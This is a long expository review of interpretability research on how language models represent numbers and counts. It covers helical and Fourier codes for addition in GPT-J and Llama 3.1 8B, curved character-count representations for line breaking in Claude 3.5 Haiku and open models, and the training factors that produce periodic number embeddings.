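Language models have far more layers and learn to add from general text. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who fitted the helix described in the previous section, also traced how GPT-J turns the helices for a and b into an answer. GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, solved 80.5% of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to measure each component's total effect on the scores of the answers, and a variant called path patching to measure only its direct effect. A component with a large total effect but a small direct one must affect the answer mostly through later components.

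Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, first copy the helices for the two numbers to the equals sign. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and feed-forward layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the answer tokens.

Relatively few components carry out most of this computation. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads together had 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 moved the inputs, five passed the finished sum on to the scores, and four did both. Of the 28 feed-forward layers, 11 accounted for 95% of the effect. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for a + b fit the feed-forward outputs increasingly well, and most of these layers' influence passed through later layers. After layer 18, more of the influence went directly to the scores. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the vector at the equals sign better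 than the vector's first 27 principal components did.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then examined single neurons. They kept the 4,587 most influential, about 1% of the total, and held the rest at their average activations. The model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. For each of these neurons, they fitted the input, meaning the weighted sum before the function f, with the formula

input(a, b) = Σ_t [ c_t · t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ]

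where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the c's and d's are fitted numbers. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. In layers 14 to 18, the fits relied mostly on the waves for a and b, and in later layers mostly on the waves for a + b, as they should if the middle layers build the sum.

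GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it uses a circular code. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A circular code predicts errors that keep the last digit, but a failure to carry would also leave an answer 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that those errors were not more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, so they attribute the errors to the last stage of the computation. The scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right one also score highly. A general tendency to score smaller numbers higher would explain why most of the errors are too low.

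Many of GPT-J's late neurons raise and lower the scores of answers in a wave with a period of about 200, although the helix has no circle with that period. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this wave separates the answers below 100 from those above, which may help explain how GPT-J handles sums above 99.

### One addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

More recently, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same calculation for questions about months, weekdays and hours as for plain sums. They changed the model's answers by moving its representation of the sum along its circles, as described in the previous section. They also located the calculation and identified some of the neurons that perform it.

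To locate it, they used distributed alignment search, which, like the procedure of Juan and colleagues, looks for a small set of directions to swap between questions. For example, if the directions for the starting month in "two months after April" are replaced with those from a question about October, the answer should become December. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping the starting month, day or hour worked in 93% to 99% of cases, and swapping the number to add worked in 96% to 99%. Just after it, the researchers could no longer change the inputs separately, but they could swap the result in 85% of cases for months, 98% for weekdays, 94% for hours and 97% for plain sums. The inputs of plain sums were harder to separate, with success rates of only 62% and 64%.

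Llama's errors support the idea that it first computes an ordinary sum. It answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when the count passed December. If it simply moved around a circle of twelve months, passing December should make no difference. For questions Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result into a plain addition problem. The model then gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of trials, so it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

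Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the module as doing several small sums in parallel. Each circle needs only the remainders of the two numbers when divided by its own period, T. For 6 + 8, the circle with T = 2 adds 0 and 0, the circle with T = 5 adds 1 and 3, and the circle with T = 10 adds 6 and 8 and wraps around to 4.

In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors lay mostly in the directions that encode the result of a plain sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. These neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with its cluster's period, and its output moves the result around the circle with that period. The table gives the model's accuracy after three changes to the layer. The questions about weekdays, months and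 hours add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | The 28 with signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The other layers stayed intact throughout, so the 28 neurons are not enough to add by themselves, but they do nearly all of layer 18's part of the addition. When only these neurons were active in the layer, most of the extra errors in plain sums occurred when both numbers were large, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods. Setting the 28 neurons to zero also lowered accuracy on questions with new wording, such as one about a deadline in a given number of days.

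Parts of this computation remain unclear. Moving the sum along its circles mostly failed for "three months after January" but worked well for "seven months after January". Feucht and colleagues don't know which number Llama uses for each weekday, because their patching results fit best if Monday is 5, but their steering results fit best if Saturday is 0. They also did not study how later layers turn 14 into February.

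### Where the multiplication happens

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that GPT-J starts with helices for a and b and produces a helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the multiplication in between, which is the central step of the Clock. They suppose that the model uses the trigonometric formulas above. Their experiments do not rule out a method closer to the Pizza, which could produce the same helix.

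Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. The helix for a worked well at the position of the first number, but the helix for a + b had much less effect at the equals sign than in GPT-J. They think that language models probably combine several methods, and that Llama's methods differ from GPT-J's because each of its neurons multiplies two weighted sums, one of them called the gate, whereas GPT-J's neurons use only one. They also note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, a close relative, respond in different patterns from those in GPT-J.

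Gated neurons could make the Clock easier to compute. If a neuron's gate follows cos a and its other sum follows cos b, their product contains the formula's cos a cos b term. Feucht and colleagues found neurons that divide the inputs in this way. One neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, while its other sum responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. By their criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons divided the inputs in questions about hours.

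In plain sums, however, all 28 neurons read both numbers with both parts. That does not prevent multiplication. If both sums follow cos a + cos b, their product is

(cos a + cos b)² = cos² a + 2 cos a cos b + cos² b

which contains the term the formula needs, along with two that other neurons would have to cancel. Feucht and colleagues offer the use of multiplication as a hypothesis. Their results place much of the step in a few neurons of one layer, which is more precise than anything known about GPT-J, but they leave open which formula those neurons follow.

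### A heuristic or a part of the Clock

Nikankin and colleagues would probably call several of these 28 neurons heuristics. One fires when an even number and an odd number are added, and another when both numbers are even. Feucht and colleagues treat this pair as the part of the module with T = 2. When they set only these two neurons to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the opposite parity. A bag of heuristics would produce the same result, since it would have lost its rules for odd and even.

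A single neuron's response can't show which account is right, because a neuron that detects a last digit may be reading a circle. The two accounts differ more in what they predict about groups of neurons. If each neuron were a separate rule, it should promote the answers that fit its rule, whatever the other neurons do. In the Clock, a neuron can push the result towards the wrong part of the circle as long as its cluster as a whole points to the right angle. Feucht and colleagues drew the outputs of Llama's neurons as arrows on each circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows within each of the clusters with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 point in various directions, but their sum points to 22. When they changed the starting hour, the combined arrow of the six neurons with period 5 turned with it and stayed close to the correct angle. This coordination is hard to explain if each neuron is a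 separate rule.

The difference between the Clock and the Pizza may also depend partly on scale. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the two are versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem states that the remainders from divisors with no common factor together identify a number within a limited range. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

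Trained networks use a looser form. A neuron that reads a wave with period 6 may respond to the set of sums that leave a remainder of 5, 0 or 1 when divided by 6. If the period does not divide the modulus evenly, the neuron responds to an approximate version of such a set. Neurons with other periods respond to other sets, and only the correct answer belongs to the sets of all the active neurons.

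McCracken and colleagues also prove that a network needs few different waves. For sums modulo 113, six randomly chosen waves are enough to give a 90% chance that the correct answer's score leads every other by at least a tenth of the highest possible score. Seven are enough modulo 1,000. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. McCracken's group found such neurons in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, whether the network was built to favour the Clock or the Pizza. Each neuron in these networks works like a rough rule, and together the neurons carry out an exact method.

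This is less certain for language models. The proof assumes that every neuron follows a wave, but the periodic fits in GPT-J lost about a quarter of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues also describe some neurons that respond when the two numbers are equal, which depends on a − b. The formula fitted to GPT-J's neurons has no term for a − b, although the Pizza's scores do depend on it. These neurons could be rules the model learned separately, or traces of a method other than the Clock.

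## Whether units and continuous curves describe the same code

The addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B look like separate rules when examined individually, but their combined output represents an angle on a circle. Other families of units may work in the same way. If each unit responds to one range of values and the ranges overlap, the family could together trace a continuous curve. "Separate units" and "a continuum" would then describe the same code. The most detailed study of this possibility examines counting rather than addition.

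### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line contains, infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word fits. None of these numbers is written in the text. To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at a fixed width, between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. In their main example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", takes up ten, including the preceding space and the full stop. Only eight characters remain, so the model starts a new line.

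Gurnee and colleagues first searched a dictionary of 10 million features that they had trained on the model's activations, and found ten that followed the character count. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Because the ranges overlap, about two features are active at most counts. The ranges also widen as the count grows, much as larger numbers sit closer together on a logarithmic number line. Together the ten features cover every count from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons in a mouse's brain that each fire at a particular location.

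They then averaged the model's vectors for each count, which gave 150 points. The six main directions accounted for 95% of the variance among these points. The points formed a curve resembling a helix in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the other three.

The features and the curve fit together. If d_i is the direction of feature i and z_i(c) its activity at count c, the point for that count is roughly

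x(c) ≈ Σ z_i(c) · d_i

Between 45 and 55 characters, one feature's activity falls as the next one's rises, so their sum moves from the first feature's direction towards the second's. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the 150 points from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. In this sense, the ten features' activities are coordinates on the curve.

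A linear probe could also predict the count from the model's vectors, with an R² of 0.985, but this shows only that the curve rises with the count along some direction. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain why a model might bend the curve further. Suppose one direction holds a value z and another holds z². The weighted sum 2cz − z² equals c² − (z − c)², which is highest when z = c. A neuron that reads both directions can therefore detect any chosen value c, which no neuron can do from z alone.

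Two experiments show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this part of its vectors. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the directions that hold the curve in one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, they also replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for some other count:

a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Changing only the six main directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line, so the position along the curve affects the decision. But moving along the curve also changes which features are active, so this result does not show that the curve describes the code better than the features do.

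### Why one dimension is too few and 150 are too many

Gurnee and colleagues argue that neither pure code would suit this task. A separate direction for each count would use 150 dimensions for a single quantity, and a single direction would place neighbouring counts too close together. Spacing the counts further apart along that direction would make the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1, and the rescaling before each layer would remove most of the added separation. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps all the vectors at a similar length and still separates neighbouring counts.

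They built a simple model to explain the curve's shape. Imagine 150 points in a ring, each similar to its close neighbours and unrelated to all the others. This pattern can require as many as 150 dimensions. Now keep only the five dimensions that preserve it best. Because the pattern looks the same from every point of the ring, these dimensions are waves: a constant, a sine and cosine that complete one cycle around the ring, and a sine and cosine that complete two. If each point was originally similar to almost nothing but itself, the similarity between points d steps apart becomes

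s(d) = [1 + 2 cos(2πd/150) + 2 cos(4πd/150)] / 5

| Steps apart | 0 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found the same pattern whether they compared average vectors, feature directions or probe weights. A simulation with no waves built in gave a similar result. Each of 100 points in six dimensions attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve.

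These ripples have a different cause from the circles in arithmetic, where numbers coincide because they share a remainder. In the ring, points 75 steps apart are slightly similar only because five dimensions are too few to keep them unrelated. A wavy pattern in a model's vectors is therefore not enough to show that the model uses remainders. The explanation also assumes that nearby counts should have similar vectors and distant counts unrelated ones. It shows that a rippled curve is the best way to fit this pattern into a few dimensions, but not why training would favour the pattern.

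### Comparing two counts by rotation

The extra dimensions also help the model compare the current count with the line width. How strongly an attention head attends to an earlier token depends on the dot product of the two tokens' vectors after each is multiplied by a learned matrix. The current token's vector encodes the count, and the vector for an earlier line break encodes the width. In the residual stream, the directions for equal counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues report that after one head's matrices were applied, the best-matching pairs had a similarity of nearly 1, and each paired a count with a slightly larger width. The head in effect rotates one curve relative to the other, so it attends strongly to the line break when the current line is almost full.

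A single circle shows why this works. If the count sits at angle θ_i, the width at θ_k, and the head turns the first by a fixed angle δ, then

score = cos(θ_k − θ_i − δ)

The score is highest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount, whatever the width. If the model represented both numbers as magnitudes, the score would be a product such as (αi + β)(γk + ε). For a given width, that product would only rise or only fall as the line grows, so it would have no peak near the end.

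One head alone still can't separate all the values, since the first head examined gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model adds the outputs of three such heads in the same layer, each with a different offset, which gives each value in this range a distinct position.

In the late layers, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie along two nearly perpendicular curves, each almost straight, so a weighted sum is enough to determine whether the word is too long for the space. On real text, a dividing plane based on average activations ranked a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time. The same task therefore involves a strongly curved code for counts up to 150 and an almost straight one for values up to about 15.

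Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

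### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of this study in February with models that anyone can download. It wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and trained linear probes on every layer to predict the position in the line.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
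| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The average vectors again formed smooth curves in the stronger models, and sparse autoencoders again gave features that peak at particular positions. But the count was easiest to read in later layers, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku a probe could already read it after layer 1. Three components held most of the variance in nearly every model, while in Claude it took six to reach 95%. In Llama 3.1 8B the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, so it barely closes within a line of text. That makes it closer to a bent line than to a circle with a short period, on which many numbers share a position.

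T-Tech points out that the probe results are correlational, and better probe results did not always go with better line-break prediction. The probe did slightly better on Pythia 160M than on Pythia 410M, yet the smaller model predicted only 36% of the line breaks and the larger one 64%. Gemma 3 4B had a low R², although models in its family predicted 64% to 75%. T-Tech also used a single line width. If every line is about 150 characters long, the number of characters left is about 150 minus the count, so the probe may have read either quantity. Gurnee and colleagues separated the two by varying the width.

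In November, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provided causal evidence for Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a similar helix in layer 5, with 96.8% of the variance in three components. Erasing those three directions made the predicted line breaks much less accurate at every width tested, while erasing three random directions had little or no effect. They also trained the model to place its counts closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks, and the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But copying just the trained model's helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The training must have changed something else that matters, so the three directions are necessary but are not the whole mechanism.

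Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same kind of comparison in the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They asked the model for sentences of a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length, with one most active early in the sentence, one midway and one late. The same heads also worked with lengths the prompt did not state. After two random strings of 30 to 50 characters, the model predicts a third string of equal length. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of the first two strings with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model tended to end the third string at about the shorter length.

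Within these heads, target lengths and current positions lie on two similar curves, with the ringing seen in Claude. In two heads, the best matches fall roughly where the position equals the length, and in the third they are somewhat skewed. This part of the evidence comes from measured similarities, not interventions, but it extends the finding to a second company's model and to other tasks.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer from scratch to predict line breaks in synthetic text of one fixed width. Such a curve formed fairly abruptly, at the same time as the model began to break lines accurately. Erasing the directions for the count had no effect before this transition, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. This timing suggests that the model comes to depend on the curve as it learns the task.

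### Brackets, indentation and tables

The pattern is less uniform for other ordered quantities. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied several in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. For each quantity, they averaged the vectors for each value and counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages.

| Quantity | Components needed |
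|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 |
| Column of a table | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 |
| Row of a table | 1–4 |
| Number of digits in a numeral | 4–5 |

They suggest the first two are simple because the token itself largely determines the value, while indentation and table rows require information from several positions.

Bassi and Tomar describe the bracket and column results as replicating the one-dimensional curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the two studies use "one-dimensional" differently. Claude's curve winds through six dimensions and is one-dimensional because a single number, the count, locates any point on it. Bassi and Tomar mean that one component captures the code, which makes it nearly a straight line. In the bracket result, that component may mostly separate "no open brackets" from "some" rather than track the count, because in Gemma 2 2B depth 0 had a direction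 of its own while depths 2 to 10 were almost identical. Probes also identified the exact depth in only 53% to 57% of new cases.

### How many units a curve needs

If a family of features only marks out a curve, the number of features might depend on the method used to find them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, demonstrated this with points on a circle. A sparse autoencoder with 4 units divided the circle into 4 overlapping arcs, one with 8 units into 8, and one with 24 into 24, so the circle has no true number of units. In a numerical simulation, a single such curve took up so many of a dictionary's 100 million units that the dictionary found only 3 million distinct features.

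In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, dictionaries of different sizes gave counting features with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line acts as a natural anchor. Michaud and colleagues also found that the splitting stopped early if the points varied in their distance from the centre of the circle, as they may in real models. The division into ten ranges could therefore reflect something about the model, although these dictionaries were all trained with the same preference for few active features.

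Results from Llama 3.1 8B are less orderly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 and examined curves for years, temperatures, weekdays and similar concepts. A curve that lies in three dimensions would ideally need three features, all active along its whole length, but the autoencoders spread each curve over many partly redundant features, most of which responded to a limited region. A researcher who looks at these features one by one sees narrow detectors, even where the model's vectors form a smooth curve. When the researchers moved the vectors gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the answers also changed gradually, as expected if the code is continuous.

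Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity from such fragmentation a "complexity tax". If ten features for the count meet ten for the line width in an attention head, a complete description has to list a hundred interactions, all of which can be summarised as one rotation of a curve. Newer methods are meant to avoid this problem by learning groups of directions. In vision models, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that such groups described activations more compactly than single directions did, with two to four dimensions for a typical concept. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) confirms that these methods can recover a curve as one unit, but reports that they still sometimes split a concept across groups.

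Features, however, can help researchers discover which quantities a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first with probes and patching because they did not know which quantities to look for. By examining features, they found the count, the line width and the characters left. Features can also reveal distinctions that a curve averaged over all line widths would hide. Three features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to roughly the same counts, from 20 to 45. One responds at all line widths, another mainly when lines are wide, and the third mainly when the line is nearly full.

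Neurons are part of the model itself, so these doubts about dictionaries do not apply to them. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for ranges and remainders in Llama 3 8B, and those neurons would exist whatever method researchers used.

### From counts to written numerals

Counting characters differs from adding numerals in ways that limit the comparison. A model builds up a count gradually, mainly through attention. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, five heads in the first layer each contribute a nearly straight piece, and these pieces add up to the curve. A short numeral is a token with its own learned vector, and feed-forward neurons do much of the addition.

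The count is also imprecise. Probes that chose among all 150 values were typically off by about five characters. That is often accurate enough to end a line in the right place, but an error of five would make a sum wrong. In this respect, the counting features resemble the pathway the same model uses for rough sizes in addition, not the one it uses for exact last digits.

Bassi and Tomar's result for numerals does not conflict with the ribbons that Kumar and colleagues fitted to individual numbers from 0 to 99. Bassi and Tomar grouped numbers only by how many digits they had, so everything from 100 to 999 shared one average. They found no clear order among these averages, and none of the leading features in the Gemma models rose or fell steadily as the numbers got larger. But averaging over so many numbers would cancel out any position on a small circle.

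The years that Bhalla and colleagues studied are more like numerals in a sum. Most of their autoencoders produced some features that tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. The last-digit features could mark out a circle with period 10, just as the counting features mark out a longer curve. But there are only ten digits, with no values in between, so each can have its own feature. The two descriptions then differ in what they imply about similarity and addition. On a circle, 6 is closer to 7 than to 1, and adding 3 turns every digit by the same angle. Neither has to hold for ten unrelated units, which would need a table of sums instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, the way the addition neurons' outputs combine is evidence for the circle. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" could be an entry in such a table or a small region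 on a pair of circles, and the published trace does not show which.

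## When a periodic pattern is a usable code, and what in training produces it

Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 don't by themselves show that a network has a code it could calculate with. Researchers have found these peaks in almost every language model they have examined, and several have taken them as evidence that models store remainders. But Fu and colleagues, who found the peaks in the widest range of models, also found them in a list of word counts, which can't do arithmetic. They counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large sample of web text and applied the Fourier transform to the counts. The same peaks presumably appeared because people write round numbers more often than others.

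Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of similarity between systems. In "spectral convergence", different systems develop the same peaks. In "geometric convergence", a linear probe can also sort the number embeddings by their remainders. They score the probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects its accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

They multiply κ by 100, so 0 is chance performance and 100 is perfect. For the last digit (T = 10), a κ of 85 means an accuracy of about 87%.

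They then trained several kinds of network, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Every number up to 999 had its own token. For the last digit, a transformer's embeddings reached a κ of 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had more Fourier power at period 10, but its κ was at chance.

### Why a peak is not enough

To see how this can happen, sort the N numbers into T groups by remainder. Let μ_r be the average embedding of the group with remainder r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. Let Φ_T be the total power at period T and at the shorter periods that fit evenly into it (for T = 10, these include 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2). Fu and colleagues prove that

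Φ_T / N = (1/T) Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖²

The right-hand side is the average squared distance between the groups' averages and the overall average. If the power is zero, all the groups have the same average, and no linear probe can separate them. Some power is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because groups with different averages can still overlap, just as people's heights in two countries can overlap even though the average heights differ. The second half of the theorem is that, for any amount of power, there are embeddings on which no linear probe does more than slightly better than chance.

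The proof uses embeddings that consist of a single value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 5, two choices of B give very different results.

| Number | e(n) with B = 0.03 | e(n) with B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 30.09 | 123 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 124 |
| 46 | 30.12 | 154 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 155 |

When B is 0.03, all the numbers up to 999 that end in 6 lie between 30 and 33, and those ending in 0 lie between 0 and 3. Nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits perfectly. When B is 31, numbers with the same last digit are spread along the whole line, 36 lies next to 40, and the best linear probe identifies the last digit correctly only about 11% of the time. Yet the power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because numbers ending in 6 are still 30 higher on average than numbers ending in 0. Even with B = 31, this power forms a clear peak, about 2.6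 times the power at neighbouring periods.

Suppose the two terms have separate directions, so that 36 becomes (30, 93) and 40 becomes (0, 124). A probe can now recover every last digit from the first coordinate alone. The power spectrum is the same as for the overlapping code, because it adds up the power in all directions. For a probe to work well, some direction must have large differences between the groups and little scatter within them. Fu and colleagues calculated the highest ratio of difference to scatter in any direction, and the LSTM's was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

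Separable remainders don't show that a code is circular either. The ten bands in the example pass the test but lie on a straight line, and ten units, one for each last digit, would also pass.

### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer fixed and altered its training text, or how much of the text it could see at once.

| Change | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
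| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens in view instead of 1,024 | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in view | 53.0 |
| 8 tokens in view | 51.7 |
| One number in view | 45.0 |
| 2 tokens in view | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random | About 0 |

In the last version, they replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random from all the numbers in the corpus. Each number stayed as common as before, but the surrounding text no longer helped predict it. The Fourier peaks hardly changed, while the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The frequencies of the numbers are evidently enough to produce the peaks, but not to make the remainders separable, which requires the numbers' context.

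Part of that context is the words around a number. The researchers replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from other documents, kept in their original order, so a pair of dates from a history page could appear in a recipe. The numbers still followed one another realistically but were no longer connected to the text, and κ fell from 85.4 to 28.8. A model that saw only one number at a time, with its surrounding words, still reached 45.0. A word like "roughly", for instance, makes a final zero more likely, though the experiments do not identify which words matter. The rest of the improvement came from seeing several numbers together and from longer passages.

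This fits Levy and Geva's guess that models learn base 10 because text often gives them a use for a number's digits. The probe's results for other remainders also fit it. In the transformer trained on unaltered text, κ was 96 for odd and even and 35 for division by 4, but close to chance for division by 3, 7 and 9, where the last digit gives no information about the remainder. For division by 5 it was 64, lower than for the last digit itself. The last digit determines this remainder, but a linear probe has to put 1 and 6 in the same group, and they are on opposite sides of a circle with period 10.

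In larger models trained on more text, the probe can also recover remainders other than the decimal ones. In Llama 3 8B, it scored 99.8 for division by 3 but was at chance for division by 7. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, it scored 84 for 7 and 92 for 9. The experiments on the smaller transformer do not explain how these models learn such remainders.

### Architecture and optimizer

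The network's design and its optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights, each matter as much as its data. Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers, AdamW and the newer Muon. They trained transformers, LSTMs and two recent recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2.

| Architecture | κ for the last digit, AdamW | κ for the last digit, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
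| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |
| LSTM | About 0 | – |

They trained the LSTM with AdamW, so the fairest comparison is with the transformer's 72 rather than its 85, and the gap is still very large. Cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input as a transformer's layers do, raised κ to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd and even. It also made the scatter within the groups much more even across directions. The original LSTM's failure was therefore not a general weakness of recurrent networks.

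Word2vec and PPMI, two older methods that build word vectors from counts of neighbouring words, reached 29 and 27 on the same text. Co-occurrence evidently carries some information about last digits, but even the transformer that received one number at a time extracted more.

### Models that only learn to add

A model can also learn separable remainders without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums alone, using two random seeds for each optimizer. In one set of sums, where numbers of up to nine digits were split into tokens of up to three digits, the models developed sharp peaks at the expected periods with both optimizers, and κ was nearly perfect for 2, 5 and 10. A stricter probe, which placed each embedding on a circle by its last digit, was right for 84% of the test numbers.

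In the other set, no number or answer exceeded 999, so each was a single token. The results varied with the optimizer and the seed, and κ stayed near chance. The circular probe was right only 11% of the time. Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to the remainders. With AdamW, one model suddenly began to solve new sums after long training, while the other never even learned all of its training examples.

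Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what happens at 1,000. In a long sum, 736 + 791 = 1527, but the model has to write 527 and carry the 1 to the next token. Each token of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

This wrapping doesn't change a number's position on circles whose periods divide 1,000, such as 2, 5 and 10. The models also used the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible answers, so learning to produce the right answer directly shaped the number embeddings. In the short sums, no total exceeds 999, so the training examples would be identical if the rule were addition modulo 1,000, modulo 1,111 or without any wrapping. These examples therefore don't particularly favor circles whose periods divide 1,000.

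The long sums also had larger numbers and far more variety, which might have explained the result. To separate these effects, Fu and colleagues trained models on the same six-digit addition task with two tokenizers. Three-digit tokens led to the usual peaks and separable remainders, but six-digit tokens, which turned most numbers into single tokens, led to neither.

They also tested whether the periods come from the decimal system by writing six-digit sums in three bases.

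| Base | Remainders the probe recovered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5, 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5, 15 |
| 16 | None |

The periods depend on how the numbers are written. Fu and colleagues use the Chinese remainder theorem to explain the failure in base 16. A remainder after division by 10 splits into remainders for 2 and 5, and a remainder after division by 15 splits into remainders for 3 and 5. But 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so any two of its factors greater than 1 share the divisor 2, and the task doesn't break into smaller independent ones.

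This can't be the whole explanation, because the network of Nanda and colleagues learned circles for addition modulo 113, which is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. The circles had periods that were not whole numbers, such as 113/14, so a probe for small whole-number remainders would have missed them. The base-16 model also had peaks, at seemingly arbitrary frequencies, so it may have used waves that the probes did not test for.

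### How word statistics can produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical account of how co-occurrence in text can create such shapes. They start from word embeddings, which depend only on how often words occur near one another. The relevant quantity for words i and j is approximately

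M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

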